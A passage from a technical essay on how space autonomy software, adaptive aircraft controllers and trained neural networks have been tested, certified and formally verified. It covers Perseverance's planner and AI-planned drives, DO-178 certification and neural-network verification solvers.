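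Steve Chien of JPL reports in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (2022), a survey of autonomy software that has flown in space, that the program had more than 100,000 lines, mostly in C and C++. Engineers tested it in normal, abnormal and extreme scenarios on a range of simulators and hardware. A safety review covered more than 80 ways in which wrong operation could harm the satellite.

The engineers also made several layers of the system enforce the same flight rules. For example, if a rule forbade pointing the camera near the Sun, the planner was not supposed to schedule such a turn. If it did, the executive could refuse the command, and if the executive failed to, the satellite's ordinary flight software and hardware could still block it. The engineers generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model. Those checks would repeat any error in the model,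 so they protected mainly against mistakes in how the planner used it.

NASA had planned a six-month demonstration of the software but kept it as the satellite's main operations system until the mission ended in 2017. Chien attributes most of the software's faults in that time to systems engineering, and few to programming errors such as bad memory allocation. The engineers had run several static analysers on all the code, which may have removed many programming errors before launch. Such tools would not have found most of the faults that remained.

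### Driving and choosing targets on Mars

People choose a Mars rover's waypoints, and the rover's AutoNav software steers between them. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, builds a height map from pairs of camera images and ranks the possible paths. *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) describes how an algorithm called ACE then estimates the highest and lowest position each wheel could reach on a path and judges the path by the worst case. This avoids calculating exactly how the rover would settle on every rock, but it also rejects some safe paths.

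ACE resembles the monitor in Sha's Simplex architecture because it can check a path regardless of how the software chose it. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) used this property in simulation, adding learned rules that sorted the paths before ACE checked them. A poor rule could waste computing time, since ACE may have to check the whole list if the top-ranked paths fail, but the chosen path would still have to pass ACE's check.

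NASA's rovers have come to use autonomous driving much more. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, report that the AutoNav software evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The previous record was 2.4 kilometres, evaluated by Opportunity's software over 14 years. On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for total distance driven on another world, reaching 45.22 kilometres. AutoNav had handled more than 90% of that distance, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026).

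Perseverance's longest drive in one day was 411.7 metres, on 19 June 2025, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). The rover has also driven about 700 metres without human review along the way.

All of Perseverance's mobility systems still worked in October 2026, which is good evidence that AutoNav avoids serious hazards on routes that people have laid out. It is weaker evidence of how the software would do on routes that nobody had examined from orbit. AutoNav also has trouble with glare in the navigation cameras, so the rover parks by mid-afternoon when driving towards the Sun.

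Choosing targets is less risky than planning a rover's path, because a poor choice usually wastes some observing time, while a poor path could lead to the loss of the rover. The AEGIS program, which NASA has used on three rover missions, searches a wide image for rocks that meet criteria set by scientists, then points an instrument with a narrower field of view at one of them. Engineers tested its nearly 30,000 lines of code on systems ranging from workstations to full rovers on Earth, and also used code reviews and static analysers.

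### The planner on Perseverance

Before October 2023, NASA's Mars rovers followed a master sequence with fixed times for activities, heating and sleep. Operators overestimated the time and energy each activity needed, because an overrun could drain the battery. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities fell short of their predictions by 28% on average.

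With the onboard planner, people still choose the activities, their priorities and the times when each may run. The planner decides exactly when to start each activity, when to heat the motors and instruments, and when the rover sleeps. It schedules the activities in order of priority, puts each into a slot that satisfies the constraints, and never goes back to move an earlier one. It can miss a better schedule as a result, but it has to share a 133-megahertz processor with the rest of the flight software.

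The simple design also made the planner easier to check. The engineers argued informally that the planner always finishes, by showing that the size of the input limits the work in each part (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). They replaced a repeated numerical search for heating times with a table, because looking up a value takes the same short time whatever the input. They also built a model to predict how long each scheduling run would take, but left it out because the gain didn't justify the extra software and testing.

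The test campaign covered 154 requirements. Engineers ran most of the tests on a software copy of the rover that worked six times faster than real time. In one test, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. The testers made A fail, and the planner correctly dropped C. It still ran the next two activities, because each required only that the one before it had finished or had never been scheduled. Rover drivers use this arrangement so that one failure doesn't cancel the rest of the day's activities. The team also adapted plans that Perseverance had already carried out on Mars and ran them with the planner in control.

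Parjan and Gaines count 57 anomalies found and resolved during the campaign, some with a correction and others with a new rule for the operators. Several of the critical ones concerned heating, which depends on the time of day and can continue while the rover sleeps.

NASA then extended the planner's control gradually. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a first trial on Mars that lasted about half an hour and used dummy activities that moved nothing. Later trials added communication and sleep, then a full Martian day of real work. More than 150 staff took a training course before regular use began on 5 October 2023. The first release could change when activities happened but not their order. A later release could reorder them, extend drives and add optional activities when there was energy to spare.

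Chien (2026), in a later talk also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that by December 2025 the planner had carried out more than 400 plans over more than 700 Martian days, revising the schedule about 16 times a day. Waldram links 25 of the mission's 159 incident reports between October 2023 and March 2025 to the new system, including its ground tools. Engineers caught far more of these problems on the ground than on the rover, and only six involved a failed activity. Most of the six came from heating settings. Flight software contributed to two, and in one of those the rover rejected a plan it had received by an unusual route.

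None of these incidents made the team go back to fixed sequences, though the team did so for a software update and while the Sun blocked communication. In at least one case, the planner also produced an unwanted result. It kept the rover's computer awake to avoid charging the battery past its limit, which drained the battery further than discarding the excess power would have. The planner was applying the limit correctly, so a proof that it met its specification would not have exposed the problem.

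### Two drives planned by Claude

In December 2025, JPL used a generative model for some of the route planning that rover drivers normally do by hand. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models analysed orbital images and slope data, identified boulders, sand ripples and other features, and produced a route with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

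Claude worked on Earth before the drives and did not directly control the rover. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, it joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the language the rover's drivers use. Engineers then ran the commands through JPL's virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this simulation checked that the commands were compatible with the flight software, while Anthropic says the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards.

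JPL says Claude created the route without input from human route planners. Anthropic adds that engineers reviewed it and made minor changes. In a narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images Claude had used, so the drivers divided the route into shorter segments there. Simulating more variables would not easily replace this kind of review, because a simulation can't correct for a ripple that is missing from its terrain data.

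Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability, because even if one route in three were bad, two good ones in a row would still happen 44% of the time. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports that the engineers estimate Claude would halve route-planning time. That saving depends on how much review the drivers still do.

### What engineers used in place of proof

The table sets out who kept which decisions in each case, and what could stop a bad one.

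| System | Decisions people kept | Protection against a bad decision | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 software | Which kinds of event to look for | The same flight rules in several layers | Static analysis; some checks generated from the planner's model |
| AutoNav | Waypoints | Worst-case check of each path | Static analysis, as for other flight software |
| Perseverance's planner | Activities, time windows and battery limits | The rover's fault protection; a return to fixed sequences | Static analysis |
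| Claude's routes | Final approval and changes | Simulation, and AutoNav during the drive | None reported |

These measures limit the damage from errors but don't show that the software has none. Chien cites 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the Space Shuttle's heavily checked software and 1.4 in a broader survey. At those rates, a 56,000-line planner like the one on Perseverance would fly with about 6 to 78 defects.

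JPL did use model checking where the problem suited it. On Curiosity, experts used SPIN to look for timing errors in critical code that ran several tasks at once, the same kind of error that stopped the Remote Agent. Parjan and Gaines write that Perseverance's flight software developers also used model checking. The only formal method Chien lists for the planner is static analysis, so the model checking was probably done on other parts of the flight software.

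Chien gives several reasons why formal methods didn't go further. To verify a planner, engineers need its model of the spacecraft and precise descriptions of its algorithm and of what counts as a valid result. They would write the two descriptions mainly for the analysis, and either could be wrong. Space missions also combine geometry, continuous quantities such as energy, and several time scales, a combination that formal tools handle poorly. Even so, he thinks formal methods may offer the best chance of reliable autonomy in the long run, because testing scales badly.

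### Why later missions did not reuse the whole Remote Agent

NASA kept much of the Remote Agent's division of labour. EO-1 had a planner and an executive, and Perseverance has one program that makes the schedule and another that adjusts it as activities finish early or late. Diagnosis from a general model was less successful. Livingstone 2, a successor to the Remote Agent's diagnosis engine, flew on EO-1 as an experiment, but NASA never used it in regular operations.

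The use of Lisp explains at best part of why no flagship mission had an onboard planner controlling most of a rover's day until 2023. NASA's future use of Lisp was already doubtful in the late 1990s, and the EO-1 team wrote its software mostly in C and C++. But switching languages would have removed that obstacle.

The evidence for institutional caution is more direct. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020), by researchers at JPL, NASA Ames and other institutions, blames "institutional barriers" for limiting autonomy on planetary missions despite successful demonstrations. The paper argues for more autonomy, which is a reason to blame institutions rather than the technology. It also recommends studying how much autonomy could save in operations, which suggests that managers did not yet have a convincing figure.

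Cost and caution are hard to separate, since much of the cost of autonomy comes from persuading mission teams that it is safe. Perseverance's planner took seven years from the start of development to regular use. Waldram lists features the team built into the flight software but decided never to switch on, including a way to choose between alternative versions of an activity. The reasons varied, but in each case the benefit did not exceed the cost of testing, training and new procedures.

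The limited need for greater autonomy probably mattered at least as much. Up to September 2025, operators sent Perseverance a new plan about every 1.7 Martian days. A rover in such regular contact doesn't need to work out its own activities from broad goals or diagnose every fault alone. Perseverance gained more from a quick scheduler that used spare time and energy. The Remote Agent's planner, at the speed it ran on its older computer, would have taken at least 13 hours to make 16 revisions a day.

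### Autonomy that never flew

The operating record includes only systems that passed their checks, or that managers thought worth checking. If engineers rejected the designs that were hardest to verify, the remaining systems would have good records even if the same methods could not have handled the rejected designs. Perseverance's unused features are identifiable examples because their code exists. Ideas that a mission dropped before anyone wrote software are much harder to count.

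The prediction that autonomy would wait for analytic verification was therefore wrong for software with narrow authority and close human supervision. It may still be right for spacecraft that must make more decisions on their own. JPL is studying a lander for Jupiter's moon Europa, where communication delays and hostile conditions would give operators less chance to correct a bad plan. Engineers could still test the software extensively in simulation, but they could not introduce it gradually through several months of short trials on Europa, as they did with Perseverance on Mars.

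## The certification record for adaptive and trained software in aircraft

Certification decisions provide a separate check on the early predictions because a manufacturer must convince a regulator before selling a civil aircraft, whereas NASA could decide for itself how much risk to take with a Mars rover. By 2008, the FAA had approved gain-scheduled controllers but none that learned in flight. It still had not approved one that learned in flight by 2024, and very probably has not as of late 2026. Regulators have made more progress with neural networks that are frozen after training.

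### How DO-178B works

DO-178B, published in 1992, was the standard for airborne software when NASA flew its neural networks on the F-15. RTCA, a private association of more than 250 aeronautical organisations, maintained it. The FAA also accepted other ways of showing that software was airworthy, but Jacklin notes that nobody had defined any, so developers generally treated the standard's guidelines as requirements.

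Under DO-178B, developers start with testable written requirements. For example, a stall warning might have to sound within half a second of the airspeed falling below 120 knots. They break this down into more detailed requirements, such as how often the program reads the airspeed, and then write the code. They also keep traceability records that link each requirement to its code and tests. A reviewer can use these records to find the code for a requirement, or to spot code that no requirement calls for.

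Each requirement needs its own tests, with pass and fail criteria chosen in advance. For the stall warning, testers might try 119, 120 and 121 knots. They then measure which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the program may contain a function that nobody asked for.

The amount of evidence depends on the worst effect a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
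|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every statement and decision, with each condition shown to affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous, such as fatal injuries to a few people | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | Nothing |

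The software that moves an airliner's control surfaces is normally Level A. For a decision such as "if the landing gear is down and the speed is low", Level A requires at least three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the gear down, and one with only the speed low.

Measuring which code ran reveals little about a neural network. A network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single input can exercise nearly all of it. The measure does not cover the weights, on which the network's behaviour depends.

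### Why requirements come first

Jacklin sorted the standard's guidelines into 25 items and judged that 19 were no harder to satisfy for adaptive software. The other six were:

- the performance requirements
- the detailed software requirements
- the verification plan
- the test cases and procedures
- the plan for certification that the developer agrees with the regulator
- the records of the software's development.

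Jacklin attributed the trouble with the last two partly to the first four. Requirements come first because the tests depend on them. In his account, incomplete or poorly defined requirements are the most common reason any software fails validation, and correcting them late means repeating the design, coding and tests.

For a conventional controller, an engineer can require a gain margin of 6 decibels and then measure it. An adaptive controller might have to "keep a damaged aircraft flyable", but an engineer can't write a pass-or-fail test for that without specifying the damage, what counts as flyable, and how soon the aircraft must be flyable.

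Requiring the network to learn the correct weights doesn't solve the problem, because there may be no single correct set. Jacklin gives the example of a network that reads two accelerometers measuring the same motion. It multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results, and its output should be five times the motion. Weights of 2 and 3 work, as do 1 and 4, or 0 and 5. All three networks would pass the same test while both sensors work, but if the second sensor fails and reads zero, they output two, one and zero times the motion.

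More simulation helps only up to a point. Trying every combination of five values for each of ten parameters takes almost ten million runs. RASCLE, a tool at NASA's Langley Research Center, could find failures in fewer runs by changing the parameters in whichever direction reduced stability fastest, but it couldn't prove that no failures existed.

Jacklin adds that certification often calls for failure rates below one in a billion. If that means per flight hour, showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. No developer can do this even for ordinary software, so regulators rely heavily on the requirements, reviews and records, which adaptive software weakens.

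The usual way of developing adaptive controllers made the records worse. DO-178B calls for developers to define their tests before writing code. Jacklin describes engineers who instead went straight to a desktop simulation, tried fixes until something worked, and kept no record of the failed attempts. They also had to find acceptable learning rates by trial and error. This approach suits research but leaves regulators with little evidence of why the final settings are right.

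### When proof can replace a test

RTCA issued a new version of the standard, DO-178C, in December 2011. Its formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets developers use mathematical proof in place of some tests. The method must be sound, which means it never reports a property as proved when the property could be false. Developers must also justify their assumptions and still run tests on the real computer.

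Proof suits adaptive software because it can cover infinitely many settings. In the one-gain controller from the section on stability proofs, the deviation x follows x′ = x − kx. Testing the gain k at 2, 3 and 4 leaves 2.5 untested. A proof can cover every gain above 1, because the rate of change of x² is 2x²(1 − k), which is negative for all such gains unless x is zero. The deviation therefore shrinks even if the gain keeps changing within that range, though a delay in the real aircraft would also impose an upper limit on the gain.

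The fullest attempt to apply the new standard to a learning controller was a study for the FAA by NASA Langley and the avionics company Honeywell. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) pointed out that testers often can't tell what an adaptive controller's output should be, because they don't know what it has learned. They concluded that DO-178B alone could not provide enough assurance, but that DO-178C and its supplements might. They thought the main problem was writing correct and complete requirements, and that testing was hopeless unless analysis guided it.

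*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), a NASA-sponsored study by the companies Rockwell Collins and SIFT, had identified the same conflict. Civil certification assumes developers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before the software enters service.

Wilkinson and colleagues tried to reduce the conflict by limiting what the controller could do. Their example flew with fixed settings until the pilot or a fault detector triggered an update. Each learned parameter had to stay within a range that guaranteed stability, and the aircraft needed a fallback in case one left its range. They set five safety objectives:

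1. Engineers show during development that the learning is stable and settles on an answer.
2. Monitors check this in flight.
3. The adaptive part takes control only when appropriate.
4. Switching it on or off does not jolt the aircraft.
5. It does not learn from noise or drift away from a good solution.

For the last objective, they suggested ignoring small input signals. The F-15 flights had already shown the drawback of a similar technique, when large dead zones kept the network from responding to a roll oscillation. Measures against bad learning can also block necessary learning, so engineers have to verify the five objectives together.

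Wilkinson and colleagues thought that regulators could accept such a controller without major changes to their framework, although their study did not represent FAA policy. But the proposal required a way to sort the possible learned settings into a manageable number of groups that behaved alike, and a way to measure how many of those settings the tests had covered. Nobody had developed either technique. The team also ran out of resources before checking all of DO-178C's objectives against its example.

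### Still no certified learning controller

In 2018, Nguyen reported that nobody had certified adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace. He condensed Jacklin's list into five gaps: design requirements, stability analysis, benchmark simulations, in-flight monitoring tools, and a certification plan. DO-178C had not closed the first gap, because it required a correct and complete set of requirements. Nguyen's draft suggested that such a set might include turbulence, structural limits, faulty sensor data, delays, and the pilot's reactions. Without standard simulations, regulators also couldn't easily judge whether a developer's own simulation was good enough.

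In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (2024), Konatala, Müller and colleagues repeated that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system, but they cited earlier publications for this, so it is not an independent check. They also flew a controller on a Cessna Citation II, a business jet certified under the European rules for large aircraft. The controller learned a simple model of the aircraft in flight and used it to choose commands. They describe this as the first such demonstration in that category of aircraft.

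The team wrote 15 requirements and tested the controller against 11 of them, including its ability to adapt when the pilots extended the flaps or landing gear. The four untested requirements covered turbulence, the speed and accuracy of the response, handling qualities, and engine failure, even though fault tolerance was a main reason for building the controller. Several requirements in the published summary specified only "acceptable" behaviour, without giving a number. This is reasonable for an experiment, but Jacklin had put the same problem first on his list 16 years earlier.

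In September 2026, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, summarised its work on AI for a conference of civil aviation authorities. The summary covered guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved controller that learns in flight. The industry's draft standard for machine learning still excludes such systems. A regulator can agree special terms with a single applicant, so an approval could exist without much publicity, though one for an airliner would probably be noticed.

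### The turn to frozen networks

While learning controllers made little progress, aircraft companies became interested in frozen networks. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives two examples of their use, perception in poor visibility and flight path prediction. Engineers can't easily write rules for these tasks, but they can collect training data.

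The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned AI", which is frozen, from "learning AI", which keeps learning during operation. The agency first released it in August 2024, according to FAA (2024) slides. Developers can assure a learned system during design. They may collect data in service to train a better version, but a passage quoted by the trade site Unmanned Airspace specifies that each new version must go through safety assurance again.

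That approach can't work for a network that produces a new version many times a second. The definition reproduced in JDA Solutions' *FAA’s ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future* calls for assurance of the learning itself, because nobody can qualify each version of a learning system. The definition doesn't ban learning in service, but developers still face the problem that Jacklin described. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's concern that such systems may get worse as they adapt, weakening "their original safety profile".

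EASA acted earlier and in more detail, publishing its first special condition for machine learning in April 2022. By May 2023, companies were using it to seek certification for systems that assist pilots of light aircraft, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*. The second issue of the agency's concept paper, from March 2024, limits how critical a trained component can be. At first, EASA will accept networks trained on labelled examples only at Level C or below, and networks trained on unlabelled data only at Level D. EASA says this is because nobody yet has suitable methods for meeting some of the objectives that apply at higher levels.

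In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, the first of two proposals responding to the European Union's AI Act. The second, planned for 2026, would apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. The consultation closed on 12 August.

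Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, and engineers can train it entirely in a simulator and freeze it before flight. Guidance on the method therefore doesn't make it possible to approve networks that learn in service. EASA asks for evidence about a model's data and training, then for control of its configuration and monitoring in use. If a network kept learning, its first update would change the approved configuration, and the evidence would no longer fully describe the network.

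The joint standard from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE is the most explicit. It will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, says the first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning completed before use, up to Level C. The presentation lists "preventing online learning" among the ways the standard limits risk.

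The committee began work in 2019. It had found that a trained network breaks traceability, because no one can link an individual weight to a requirement as they can a line of code. The draft deals with this by treating the network and the processing of its data as one unit, and setting requirements for the unit's performance and the quality of the data. Once in use, the network counts as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or not. Because its weights are fixed, automated solvers can also analyse it, and their results could become part of the evidence.

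The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. At that time, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

The current drafts ban learning in service, and their Level C limit would also keep even a frozen network from serving as an airliner's main flight controller, which is normally Level A. A developer could instead give the network a less critical role and rely on a conventional monitor and backup, as ASTM standard F3269 describes.

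### Did certification keep out useful technology?

Military users didn't have to wait for civil approval. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Boeing used adaptive control in production of the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. They also list the Mission Adaptive Wing, which NASA and the Air Force tried on an F-111. The munition is evidence that adaptive control can be useful and reliable enough for a mass-produced weapon. But each munition makes one short flight with nobody on board, so its record can't show that adaptive control is safe enough for an airliner.

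The technology was adopted where civil rules did not apply, which gives some support to the view that certification held it back. The F-15 results also lend some support, since adaptation greatly increased the stability margin after one type of simulated failure. The process is also somewhat circular, because there is no approved controller to use for comparison until a regulator approves the first one. The first applicant would bear the cost of working out what evidence is enough, and its competitors would benefit. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods for AI is a barrier to the market.

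Supporters of adaptive control can also argue that regulators ask the wrong question, because even an unreliable adaptive controller might save lives if the alternative is a crash. A conventional controller doesn't have to handle the loss of half a tail.

This argument works only if the controller does nothing on other flights. Suppose that once in 100 million flight hours, an aircraft suffers damage that only an adaptive controller could overcome. An always-active controller that succeeded in every such emergency would still have to cause fewer than one crash per 100 million hours to do more good than harm. Jacklin had warned that a malfunctioning adaptive controller could make a healthy aircraft unflyable. A controller that waits for a trigger, like the one in the FAA study, would reduce this risk, but the trigger must also be reliable.

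The uneven results of the F-15 and F/A-18 flights also suggest that regulators were right to be cautious. The developers had not established what counted as good enough, so regulators would have struggled to judge such results. A less demanding standard would have let the controllers into service without settling what was acceptable.

Both interpretations assume that regulators rejected these systems, but Jacklin and Nguyen report only that the FAA had approved none. The mixed flight results and likely cost may have deterred manufacturers from applying. The case for caution is the stronger of the two for controllers like the F-15's, which learned continuously and had many weights. It is weaker for a controller with a few bounded parameters, a reliable trigger and measurable requirements. The 2016 study suggested that the existing rules could accommodate such a controller, but recommended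 a trial on a real system to find out.

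## Proving properties of trained neural networks: solvers and competitions

The fixed weights that make frozen networks acceptable under the draft standards also make proofs easier. A frozen network is a long formula made of multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear functions. Engineers can therefore use a solver to check whether any input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tested, would produce an unacceptable output. In the early 2000s, researchers could do this only for very small networks, but they can now do it for some networks with millions of parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers).

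### Bounds between test points

An aircraft's fuel gauge may use a large look-up table to convert sensor readings into a quantity of fuel. A neural network can store the same information more compactly, but networks had a reputation for being unpredictable. In the patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, Zakrzewski argued that this reputation confused training with use. Training can be unpredictable, but a trained network always gives the same output for the same input. He concluded that certifying a trained network should be no harder than certifying a look-up table.

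He presented the method to other researchers in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001). Engineers run the network at evenly spaced test points and calculate K, a limit on how fast its output can change. Suppose that K is 3 for a network with one input, and that two test points 0.1 apart give outputs of 2.0 and 2.1. Between those points, the output can't rise above

(2.0 + 2.1)/2 + (3 × 0.1)/2 = 2.2

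or fall below 1.9, because it would have to change faster than K allows. A similar calculation limits the difference between the network and the table it replaces. If the limits are too loose, engineers can use a finer grid.

For a network with one hidden layer, K comes directly from the weights:

K = s · Σ |w| · ‖v‖

For each hidden unit, w is its output weight and ‖v‖ is the length of its vector of input weights. The steepest slope of the nonlinear function is s. K is usually too high because the sum is calculated as if every unit were at its steepest at once and pushed the output in the same direction.

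Zakrzewski's method could rule out the unexpected jumps that Mackall and colleagues told engineers to look for, but only in networks with few inputs. With 100 test values per input, three inputs require a million points and five require ten billion. He also warned that the limits the method proved were only as reliable as the fuel tank model used to produce the data. Such a proof would not have exposed the wrong nozzle data in the F-15's frozen network.

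Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, borrowed a method from software verification. They replaced the network with a simpler abstract version that covered everything the real one could do, then checked it with the solver HySAT. If the abstract version was safe, so was the real network. If the solver found a violation that the real network could not produce, they made the abstraction more precise and tried again.

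A later survey, *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), called this paper "seminal" and said the next problem was scaling to networks of relevant size. In 2017, researchers verified networks with 300 units and described them as ten times larger than any that existing methods could handle, which implies an earlier limit of a few dozen units.

### Interval bounds and splitting

Many networks that researchers verify use the ReLU function, relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The simplest way to analyse such a network is to follow the range of possible values through it, layer by layer. *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder, 2009) used intervals in this way to obtain guaranteed bounds, and named heavy computation and the "dependency effect" as two major drawbacks.

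A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the dependency effect. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval bounds allow y to be as high as 2. But y is the absolute value of x, and its true maximum is 1. The interval method bounds each term separately, although both depend on the same x and can't both equal 1.

Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x is zero or positive, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. The cases cover the whole range, so y never exceeds 1.

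Branch and bound turns this into a general method:

1. The solver calculates bounds on the output. If they meet the specification, this part of the problem is finished.
2. If they don't, the solver looks for a counterexample, an input that breaks the specification.
3. If it finds none, it picks a ReLU whose input could still be positive or negative and creates one case for each sign.
4. It repeats these steps for each case.

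Once the sign of every ReLU's input is known in a case, the network is linear there and standard methods can give an exact answer. The search therefore always ends, at least in exact arithmetic, but *n* undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. In practice, good bounds settle many cases after a few splits.

The leading solvers get better bounds by using sloping lines instead of fixed numbers. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both terms gives

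y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, so the solver proves the bound without splitting. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the real function add up, so the solver usually has to split as well. If the network has only a few inputs, splitting the input ranges may be quicker than splitting the ReLUs.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The 300-unit networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Madhukar, 2022), the system used to be a 2-gigabyte look-up table. The prototype replaced it with 45 networks of about 13,000 parameters each, which would total less than 3 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, scores each of five possible advisories, and recommends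 the one with the lowest score.

Guy Katz and colleagues presented their solver in *Reluplex* (2017) and tested it on ten properties of these networks. One property is that when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must never give its best score to "clear of conflict", the advisory that no turn is needed.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function, such as an input of −1 with an output of 0.5 instead of 0. It then corrects one of the two values and adjusts the rest of the solution to fit. It considers a ReLU's two linear cases separately only if such corrections don't work, so it often avoids checking most of the possible cases.

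Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, even for simple properties. This puts it in the same class as the puzzle 3-SAT, in which someone has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. A network can represent such a puzzle. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. The unit

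relu(c − a − b)

equals 1 in that case and 0 in every other. A network can start from 1 and subtract one such unit for each clause, so that its output reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A few more ReLUs rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A solver that can always decide whether the output reaches 1 can therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

NP-completeness does not show that verification needs exponential time. One method may have to check all 2ⁿ cases in the worst case, but another might need far fewer. The result also concerns the problem in general, so it doesn't rule out quick proofs for a particular network that engineers want to use.

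### The 2026 competition

Developers have compared their solvers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 solvers. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the specification in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

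Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, showing that the specification held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Better algorithms probably explain much of the improvement since 2017, but the tools also ran on powerful graphics processors, and developers have had years to tune them for these particular networks.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
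|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises an aircraft whether to turn | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Collins RUL | Predicts how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| cGAN | Generates a picture of a vehicle and estimates its distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CORA | Classifies small images | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
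| CIFAR-100 | Classifies small images into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the cGAN networks had 68 million parameters, but the best tools solved nearly all the cGAN problems, probably because the networks had only five inputs. These tools solved a smaller share of the CIFAR-100 problems, where the networks were much smaller but had 3,072 inputs. The CIFAR-100 problems were also harder than average by design, since the people who proposed them had removed the images that a basic method could verify.

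The overall figure of 94% likewise depends on which problems people proposed. Nearly a third of them came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits, and it solved 46% of the problems. He also proposed a harder benchmark of 60 problems, 18 of which α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve in 1,000 seconds each. The best tool solved 38 of the 60.

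Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. One of the networks behind Kaulen's benchmark classified 84% of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that 66% of the images would still be classified correctly if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. For a network trained to tolerate changes four times larger, the figures fell to 57% and 35%.

Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. AI can therefore help people write verifiers faster, though someone still has to show that such a program is correct.

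### Errors in the verifiers

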